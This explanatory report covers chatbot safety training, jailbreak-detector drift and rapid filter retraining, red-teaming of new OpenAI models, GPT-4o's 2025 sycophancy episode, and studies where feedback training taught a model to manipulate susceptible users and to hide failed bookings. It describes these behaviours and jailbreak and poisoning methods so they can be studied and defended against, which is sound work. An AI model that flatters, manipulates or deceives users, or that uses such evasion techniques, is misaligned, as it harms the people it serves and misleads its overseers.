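Meta trained the bot on replies labeled as bad using a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on a training example, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

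For good replies, the method uses the ordinary loss, which makes the text more probable. For bad replies, it goes through the text word by word. (Strictly, it uses tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) At each position, the model gives every possible next word a score. The method takes the score of the word in the bad reply, *b*, then picks another word from among the model's own top choices and takes its score, *a*. The loss for that position is

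log(1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Suppose the bad reply is "Your friends are idiots", and the model scores "idiots" at 5 and the alternative word "right" at 3. The loss is log(1 + exp(2)), or about 2.1, so training lowers the score of "idiots" and raises that of "right". Once "idiots" scores 3 points below "right", the loss is only about 0.05, and training barely changes either score.

The Cringe loss is the negative logarithm of the reward-model formula in the first section, applied to single words instead of whole replies.

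The total loss is the ordinary loss on good replies plus α times the Cringe loss on bad ones. The developer chooses α to control how much the bad examples matter.

An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad word without comparing it with a particular alternative. Adolphs and colleagues tested both methods on a chatbot that had to answer toxic comments from Wikipedia. A classifier rated 59.4% of its replies safe before the training, 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after Cringe training. They then had the retrained chatbot write new replies, labelled those with the classifier and trained it again, which raised the share rated safe to 99.9%. The same classifier labelled and scored the replies, but a separate toxicity scorer, Perspective, gave similar results.

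The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that the model's other top predictions are acceptable, so a model that ranks several insults highly may just learn to swap one for another. It also penalises every word of a bad reply, including harmless ones such as "your" and "friends".

Meta first tried the Cringe loss on a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters. Training directly on users' clicks helped only slightly, raising the share of replies that the reward model rated good from 83.3% to 85.1%. When the reward model labelled the logged replies instead, the share rose to 90.4%.

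### Teaching the bot to change the subject

Replies that were better in general were not safer. The table shows how the small model performed after Xu and colleagues added different kinds of safety training. "Overlap" measures how closely the model's wording matched replies that experts had provided. The last four columns give the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe, in conversations ranging from ordinary (level 0) to the most hostile (level 3).

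| Training | Rated good | Overlap | Safe, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| General feedback | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| General feedback, plus: | | | | | | |
| Penalties for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| One stock safe reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
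| Varied safe replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies, with penalties for using them in harmless conversations | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| All of the previous row, plus penalties for unsafe replies | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

General feedback did not improve safety, even though the reward model had learned partly from safety data. At level 3, the model retrained on this feedback scored 4.4 points lower than the original. That gap could be chance with a sample of about 500 replies per level, the size suggested by the safety figures, which are all multiples of 0.2%. Meta's researchers suspected that the reward model gave weight to too many other qualities, and that some of the replies it approved were unsafe.

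The researchers then used the retrained safety classifier to find unsafe replies in the logs and penalised them with the Cringe loss. This made the bot much worse at conversation and barely any safer. It often became incoherent, probably because the penalties taught it what to avoid in a hostile conversation but not what to say instead. Penalising the harmless words in each unsafe reply may also have contributed.

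The next method came from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, which had introduced a way of building safe behaviour into the generator itself, so that it would not depend on a separate filter. The researchers took each conversation that had led to an unsafe reply and replaced that reply with "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" They then trained the model on the result as a good example.

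The bot gave safe replies 99.4% of the time in the most hostile conversations, but it also used the stock sentence in harmless ones, and the reward model rated only 39.7% of its replies good. The sentence appeared so often in the training data that the bot could do well by producing it while making little use of the conversation.

To make the safe replies depend more on the context, the researchers wrote several templates and filled in a name or topic from the user's last message. If a user ranted about a football club, for example, the bot said that the club seemed to be a sensitive subject. This raised the share of good replies to 87.7%, but the bot still changed the subject too often.

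The fix was to add harmless conversations in which the same kind of safe reply counted as a bad example. Training now rewarded these replies after abuse and penalised them after small talk, so the bot had to use the conversation to judge when one was appropriate. It was as safe as before, and the reward model classified 90.4% of its replies as good, the same share as with general feedback alone.

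Also penalising the unsafe replies made little further difference. With 500 replies per level, the difference between 99.6% and 99.8% is one reply.

The penalties covered harmless conversations in general, but the results do not show how the bot handled those about painful subjects. A chatbot that offers to change the subject may not help someone who wants to talk about a relative's suicide. Newer chatbots are meant to give a safe, useful answer in such cases instead of a stock refusal.

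The near-perfect safety scores may also overstate how safe the bot was, because the same classifier found the unsafe training examples and scored the results. A score of 99.6% therefore shows that the bot had learned to satisfy this classifier. People might have objected to more of the replies, but the researchers did not ask anyone to judge them.

### The full-size model

People did judge the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on the logged conversations over three rounds, using the Cringe loss with labels from the reward model and the retrained safety classifier. Meta also left out approved replies from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. The description of this training does not mention the safe replies that had worked well in the small model, so Meta may not have used them.

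Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original bot's replies good and 94.4% of the new one's. The share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as going off topic or ignoring the user's last message. The first round of training did not reduce inappropriate replies.

The test used 213 conversations that Meta had selected because their contexts were safe. The rates crowdworkers had found earlier imply that about 60% of the original bot's inappropriate replies came from adversarial conversations, so the test mostly left out the situations where the bot did worst. The test was also small for measuring something as rare as inappropriate replies. Xu and colleagues do not say how many replies crowdworkers rated, but if it was 500 per model, the number of inappropriate replies would have fallen from six or seven to two.

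Meta also put both versions on its public website, where the share of replies that users flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.15% to 0.07%. This sample did not exclude hostile users, but it covered only 957 conversations, or about 11,600 replies at the usual length, so the comparison depends on a couple of dozen flags at most. It adds very little evidence, because users missed the great majority of inappropriate replies and were often wrong about the ones they flagged.

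### The retrained filter

Meta also retrained the safety classifier that checked the bot's replies. Its F1 score for unsafe messages in the BlenderBot conversations rose from 51.4% to 98.4%, the largest improvement in the experiment.

The comparison is biased against the old classifier, which was running while Meta collected the conversations. Whenever it caught an unsafe reply, the bot sent a stock reply instead, so the unsafe replies left in the logs were the ones it had missed. Any reasonable replacement would look good on a test made up of those misses, and the new classifier had also trained on labelled messages from the same conversations.

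Xu and colleagues also tested both classifiers on four older collections of messages. Scores changed by less than half a point on three of them, but on the fourth the F1 score fell from 86.2% to 78.7%. Their conclusion that performance on standard public data was unaffected is therefore true of only three of the four collections.

In that collection, crowdworkers had deliberately written messages that were hard to classify, such as abuse without swear words. The new classifier may have become worse at recognising disguised abuse as it learned what BlenderBot and its users typically wrote. It may also have started flagging more harmless messages. Either change would lower F1.

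## Ten months of jailbreak prompts

Meta tested BlenderBot's new safety classifier on conversations from the same period as its training data. A deployed filter always faces later traffic, and people who write jailbreaks have a reason to make their prompts look different from the filter's training data. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector gets worse as jailbreaks change, using ones that circulated in 2023.

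They define distribution shift narrowly. The mix of prompts may change from week to week, but the correct label for any particular prompt stays the same. The detector's old training examples therefore never become wrong. They just look less and less like the prompts that arrive. (A developer that rewrites its policy has an extra problem, because some of the old labels then do become wrong.)

### Rebuilding a year of traffic

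Privacy rules keep researchers from testing detectors on companies' own traffic, so Piet and colleagues built a substitute dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. These were universal jailbreaks, reusable texts with a gap where the user inserts any harmful request. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of the site's data, which let the researchers estimate each jailbreak's daily votes.

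They used the votes to simulate how jailbreaks spread, drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. For each draw, they tossed a coin to decide whether to imitate a novice or an experienced user. The novice picked jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and so tended to find the famous ones. The experienced user followed trends, picking in proportion to how fast the votes were rising.

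Suppose an old jailbreak has 900 votes and gains one a day, while a new one has 100 votes and gains nine a day. The novice picks the old one 90% of the time and the experienced user picks the new one equally often, so each jailbreak would account for about half of that day's use.

The remaining jailbreaks come mostly from JailbreakHub, an existing collection gathered from places such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were poor. Only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks were universal, and many of the others were long role-play scenarios written for a single purpose.

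WildChat had the opposite problem, with 54 jailbreaks among its supposedly harmless prompts. The researchers found them by running every prompt through Mistral 7B, a small open model, and reading the 1,200 that drew toxic replies. A jailbreak that failed against Mistral could still be labeled "harmless" in the data.

Each jailbreak that lacked a harmful request got a different one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests. But all 3,000 samples from JailbreakChat use the same 76 jailbreak texts, about 40 times each. Some repetition is realistic, since real users also copy jailbreaks that work, but it makes detection easier because a text the detector learns in April will probably appear again in May.

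The simulation also treats the day a jailbreak's votes peaked as the day it first appeared, which leaves out the period when only a few people knew about it.

### Missing more each month

The detector was a version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta language model, fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The researchers first trained it on one month of labelled data and did not update it afterwards. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

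That decline is based on few prompts. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the ten months, the last month had about 390, and the detector missed about 21 of them. Many of the prompts share the same text, so a few new jailbreaks could account for all the misses.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using either correct labels from people or the detector's own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed over the whole period, at two thresholds.

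| Detector | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the looser threshold allows ten times as many false alarms. PromptGuard, an off-the-shelf detector from Meta, missed 13.1% at the looser threshold.

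The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the margin of error at both thresholds was two percentage points for the detector without retraining and less than a tenth of a point for the retrained detectors. Retraining clearly helped, but at the stricter threshold the true figure without retraining could be from about 2% to 6%.

### Learning from its own labels

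In the version without human labels, called self-labelling, the current detector labels each week's prompts. The researchers add these prompts to the training set as if every label were correct, then train a new detector on everything collected so far.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works when jailbreaks change slowly, even though those labels add no outside information. Suppose someone alters a familiar jailbreak and the detector scores the new version at 0.9 instead of 0.99. The label is still right, and retraining on this example helps the detector recognise similar texts. The next alteration might then score 0.8, where the original detector would have given it only 0.4. Each detector only has to recognise jailbreaks up to a week newer than its training data.

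The same process backfires when a jailbreak is so unfamiliar that it scores 0.1. The detector labels the prompt as harmless, and retraining on that label teaches the next detector to do the same with similar prompts. OpenAI's active learning in 2022 also tended to miss harmful texts with low scores, but most of those texts stayed out of the training data, whereas self-labelling adds them with the wrong label.

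The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelling detector could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate. At a 0.3% rate, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector that got human labels every week. When they also retrained it only every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same share as a detector they never retrained.

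Attempts to save computing power also made detection worse. Retraining the detector only on the half of the data it was least sure about raised its miss rate at a 1% false positive rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly higher than with no retraining. Active learning also favours uncertain examples, but it has people label them. Here the detector labelled them itself, and its labels are most likely to be wrong on those examples.

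The researchers also tried to reduce the amount of training by updating only a small final layer and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Trained this way on human labels, the model missed 0.1% of jailbreaks. Trained on its own labels, it missed 4.4%, more than the 3.6% it missed without retraining. Since updating the final layer was enough to learn the new jailbreaks from human labels, the problem was the model's own labels.

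Real traffic would be harder still, because jailbreaks are much rarer there than in this dataset, where they make up about one in six prompts. On this dataset, a detector that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would correctly label about 3,890 jailbreaks and mislabel about 20 harmless prompts, producing a very clean training set.

But if only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the same rate as the harmful replies in the first section's example, the same detector's false alarms would outnumber the real jailbreaks by about ten to one. A detector trained on those labels would probably start to flag many more harmless prompts. A developer could avoid this by having people check the flagged prompts, about 1,100 in every million, but that wouldn't catch the jailbreaks the detector had missed.

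### Testing what a prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on a new kind of jailbreak, using two programs that automatically search for text that defeats a model's safety training. People wrote the jailbreaks in the 2023 data, and none of them resemble the programs' output. The detector caught only 9% of the prompts from one program and 12% from the other.

The researchers had built a second method for such cases, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and tests whether it also unlocks other harmful requests:

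1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the chatbot's reply. If the reply looks harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests in its place, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to Mistral 7B.
4. The moderation service checks the ten replies. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

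Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful replies prevents one common false alarm. If a prompt contains a long, violent story, the model may just continue the story and give ten violent replies, whatever requests the monitor inserts. Those replies count as only one kind of harm, whereas a universal jailbreak gets an answer to each of the ten requests.

This method caught 40% of the prompts from the first program and 59% of those from the second. Among prompts that had produced a harmful reply, it caught 51% and 79%. The test used thousands of prompts but only 56 different attack texts, so another sample could give quite different figures. Many of the misses happened at the second step, because the language model had trouble separating the request from text that was partly nonsense.

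On the ordinary jailbreaks from 2023, the monitor did worse than the retrained detector. At a 1% false positive rate it missed 18.5% of them, though most of these had not obtained a harmful reply. It missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had obtained one.

The monitor needs no training, so it has no training data to go out of date, but it depends on the moderation service. The process may stop at the first step if the chatbot's harmful reply is mildly worded or in a language the service handles badly. The monitor also misses jailbreaks written for one particular request, since these don't work on others. Because it needs the chatbot's reply, it is better suited to discovering a new jailbreak than to blocking its first use.

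Combining the retrained detector with the monitor raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Of the jailbreaks that the detector missed, 57% had obtained a harmful reply, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts use the monitor to discover new kinds of jailbreak and then add examples to the detector's training data.

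### From one example to a thousand

An analyst who has just discovered a new kind of jailbreak may have only one example of it. In *RAPID RESPONSE*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer can retrain a filter from so little data.

The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak, including encoded requests, requests hidden inside another task and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each kind, they gave a language model a successful example and had it summarise the strategy, then write a similar jailbreak for a different harmful request. They repeated this 1,000 times per kind. They then used the generated jailbreaks, together with harmless prompts from WildChat, to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a Meta filter that reads prompts before the main model does.

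After the filter was trained from one example of each kind of jailbreak, the success rate of those kinds fell by 99.6% on average. Peng and colleagues had also prepared a changed version of each kind that the filter never saw in training. Some added misspellings and translated words, while others switched to a different code or hid the request inside a different task. The success rate of these changed versions fell by 93.6%.

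Both reductions are large, but the difference between them matters. A jailbreak that worked 480 times in 1,000 attempts before the retraining (an invented figure) would afterwards work about twice in its original form and about 31 times in the unseen version. An attacker with a 3% chance per attempt has about a 50% chance of at least one success in 23 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the filter on copies of the one real example, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting seen and unseen versions together. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. Both training sets were the same size, so the filter benefited from the variety and not just from more training.

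The strength of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Moving from the weakest model, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with 405 billion, lowered the success rate by about 40%, for example from 2% to 1.2%. The improvement was uneven, and other kinds of filter hardly gained from a stronger model, possibly because safety training can make a model refuse to write jailbreaks. A capable model that often refuses, or that writes a thousand very similar variants, may be less useful than a weaker one.

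How well a fix carried over to new versions of an attack also depended on the type of filter. One alternative filter used regular expressions, which match specific patterns of text. Given a single example, it cut the success of the original attacks more than fifteen-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage against unseen versions than the fine-tuned filter did. This is to be expected, since a pattern written for one phrasing may not match another.

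A simple classifier trained on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, also did relatively badly on unseen versions. A language model did better, even without fine-tuning, when given the five most similar known jailbreaks with each prompt. The filters that worked best on unseen versions were therefore those that gave a language model the whole prompt and relevant examples. They may have detected some of the strategy as well as the wording.

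The fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the harmless prompts used to train and test it came from the same source, WildChat. Harmless prompts that resemble a jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-play, would have been a harder test.

The experiment also starts when the developer already knows that a jailbreak has succeeded, which sets *d* to 1 in the formula from the first section. Some harmful replies have to get out before anyone can respond to them. Peng and colleagues consider this acceptable when each failure does little damage, but possibly inadequate when a single reply could do a lot. They also warn that attackers who learn how the developer retrains the filter may design jailbreaks to get around it. The experiment didn't test this, because its unseen versions were fixed in advance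 and not adapted to the new filter.

### Attackers held out of training

Developers now train the generator itself against large numbers of machine-written jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training and testing Astra with automated attackers such as GPT‑Red, a model that OpenAI uses to find prompts that defeat its other models.

OpenAI also keeps past jailbreaks as regression tests, rerunning them on each new model to check that old fixes still hold. It found no significant regressions in Astra. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One measured part of this automated testing took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or 23 years on a single GPU. Unlike outsiders, the attackers could see the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies.

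Regression tests are weak evidence of how a model will handle new attacks, and so are tests drawn from the same data as its training. OpenAI reported tests of prompt injection in its system card for GPT‑5.2, an earlier model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a tool's output. OpenAI warned that the tests came from the same data as the training and so could not show how the model would handle new attacks.

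OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, without the filters that protect the released product. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI reports only the combined result for both halves, but we can calculate the worst possible result for that attacker's half by assuming that it contained every failure.

| Type of request | Refused by GPT‑5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT‑6 Astra | Astra's lowest possible rate on the held-out half |
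|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Astra's training therefore carried over to the held-out attacker, even on the least favourable assumption. This is less certain for GPT‑6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in that family. Luna refused 73.0% of the severe biology jailbreaks overall, so its refusal rate on the held-out half could be as low as 46%.

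Astra's improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol looks bigger than it is. The attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly, and none of the prompts were written to defeat Astra. A fixed set of prompts also cannot show what happens when an attacker adapts.

OpenAI tested that separately, with attackers that converse with the model and change their approach based on its replies. It had kept these attackers out of training too, and says they are quite different from the ones it trained on. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, so more attempts make the test harder. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test.

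Prompt injection can still succeed when attackers try repeatedly. In an outside test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed at least once against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

The training made Astra a little more likely to refuse legitimate questions about biology. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT‑5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of severe biology requests and Astra to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless biology questions rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a larger change when it tested the models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. Across all subjects, OpenAI found Astra less likely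 than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, so unnecessary refusals seem concentrated in the areas where the developer is most worried about misuse.

A fix can also disappear from one model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of GPT‑6 Astra's successor in the weeks before its November release. SecureBio asked the model for help evading biosecurity screening. With the separate biology filters switched off, earlier models, including GPT‑6 Astra, had shown refusals on this test, but an early version of GPT‑6.2 Astra rarely refused. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and the updated model it received on November 6 refused every request even without the filters. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

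## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and users' approval

Retraining can also introduce a new fault without any attacker being involved. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, partly using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and the new version became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about going hungry at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

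OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many of them.

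### A reward for being liked

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Some measure whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company did not publish how much weight it gave each reward, or measure how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

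OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release checks did not test for it. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users, who did not cause this problem.

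Testers were uneasy about the model, but its results were good, and OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on all three, so the trial was a poor check on a model trained partly on approval.

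Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to holding back a model over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when trial results are good and the only evidence of the problem is a rough measurement or testers' judgement. It planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

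OpenAI continued to use feedback from users. In its first account of the update, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret a reply, but not when they stay happy with a harmful one. A developer can also replay logged conversations through a new model before release and inspect the replies. This check doesn't depend on users' approval.

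### When a harmful reply pleases the user

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a message that will frighten a former partner, as in the earlier example, and it writes one for each of them. If 90% are pleased, and 5% of both the pleased and the displeased users click a feedback button, the developer gets 45 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down.

Now suppose the chatbot refuses and offers to help with a calmer message, and only 40% of users are pleased. The developer gets 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Anyone who searches the complaints for bad replies will find six times as many complaints about the refusal as about the threat.

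When users don't flag a harmful message, the chatbot remains as likely to write it as before. BlenderBot's users, for example, did not flag roughly 96% of its inappropriate replies. Approval is worse, because training on it makes the chatbot more likely to write the message again.

Other rewards can outweigh users' approval, but they may do so less well for some kinds of harm than for others. In the invented example below, a quality score makes up 80% of the total reward and the share of pleased users makes up 20%.

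| Reply | Quality score | Share of users pleased | Total reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open threat | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Refusal to write it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Veiled threat | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Refusal to write it | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The quality score easily detects the open threat, so training favours the refusal, but it barely detects the veiled threat, so approval decides the result. Training would favour the open threat only if the weight on approval exceeded 55%, whereas the threshold for the veiled threat is just 17%. A developer could therefore add a modest reward for approval, test the model on blatant threats and see no change.

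Average approval would not reveal the problem either. If one chat in 10,000 contained such a request, switching from refusals to threats would raise overall approval by 0.005 percentage points. No trial would detect a change that small, and if one did, the change would count as an improvement.

There is good evidence that people like replies that flatter them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, on average, than other replies. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morality.

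Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in feedback from real users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which people handed their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs up more often than average.

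Severe cases were rare in a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate the conversations, mostly for potential rather than actual harm, because a chat rarely shows what happened next.

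Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted for them later came back and said they regretted it, using phrases like "it wasn't me". A thumbs up clicked when the draft arrived would not reflect that regret.

Replacing users' clicks with an ordinary reward model may not solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. They note that some people may want to defer to a chatbot, in which case their approval is sincere and lasting.

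### Learning which users to manipulate

GPT‑4o's flattery was widespread enough that OpenAI noticed it within days. A model that behaved badly only with the users who rewarded it would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval can produce such a model, at least with simulated users. Repeating the experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

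They started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and put it in four situations:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or drugs.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, which only the chatbot can see.
- A user asks whether to try something risky for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

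The situations came in 28 versions, and another language model wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for them. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to thousands of simulated users, each played by a language model that rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on this feedback, then repeated the process with the updated version.

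When all the simulated users were willing to reward harmful replies, the chatbot became much less safe within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

This is not very surprising, since the training rewarded these replies. The more important experiment used the therapy chatbot and made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot had notes that described the gameable users as easily led and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

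The chatbot treated gameable users about as badly when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share. In their summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share, because a model only needs enough examples to learn from. Nobody knows what share of real users is gameable, but 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

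The researchers' method of choosing examples may also have magnified this small group's influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs up. If all the gameable users' conversations were in that top 6.25%, they would have made up 32% of the positive examples but only 2% of all conversations. The same could happen with a real chatbot if delighted users are more likely to click thumbs up.

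The chatbot could learn to identify gameable users without notes calling them gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers made users gameable if their favourite colour was red rather than blue, and the chatbot learned to use this to tell them apart. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it had to infer each user's group from the rest of the conversation, and made more mistakes. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, who didn't reward it for harmful behaviour.

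### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they reduced the behaviour only slightly. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and training on approval often did not change the scores. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. The test questions contained no sign that the person asking was gameable, so the chatbot had no cue to behave differently.

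The researchers' second attempt was to filter the training data. They used GPT‑4o‑mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training the chatbot. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every case.

In the booking situation, filtering backfired. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began trying to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This also avoided admitting the error and was harder to detect. It happened even though the researchers had told the filter that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

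The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-choice situations, it missed subtle manipulation, so harmful examples stayed in the data. With the therapy and political chatbots, it removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbots still learned to be harmful.

The researchers attribute the second failure to the chatbot learning from differences among the examples that remained after filtering. If "one drink won't hurt" passes the filter and gets a higher rating than "try to get through tonight without one", the chatbot learns that more indulgent replies earn higher ratings. It may then encourage heavy drinking even though no remaining example did. If they are right, developers need to check which acceptable replies users preferred, as well as delete the harmful ones from the logs.

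These experiments can't show how often this would happen with real users, because the simulations were unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and risky choices turned out well for the users who made them. But for this to happen, real feedback only has to resemble the simulated feedback for some users, and the Claude data suggests that it sometimes does.

Deliberately false feedback can also do damage, and Meta's researchers had only limited success in filtering it out. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. They trained a small open model on 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of them poisoned, and it then wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding questions. Companies may screen out some of this feedback, but the experiment could not test their private safeguards.

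### What users write in their next message

A developer can see from a thumbs down that someone was unhappy, but not why. The reason is often in the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* looked for reactions in these follow-up messages in WildChat and in LMSYS‑Chat‑1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots.

In the conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The researchers learned a good deal about users from this feedback, for example when users rephrased a request, asked for missing details or corrected a mistake.

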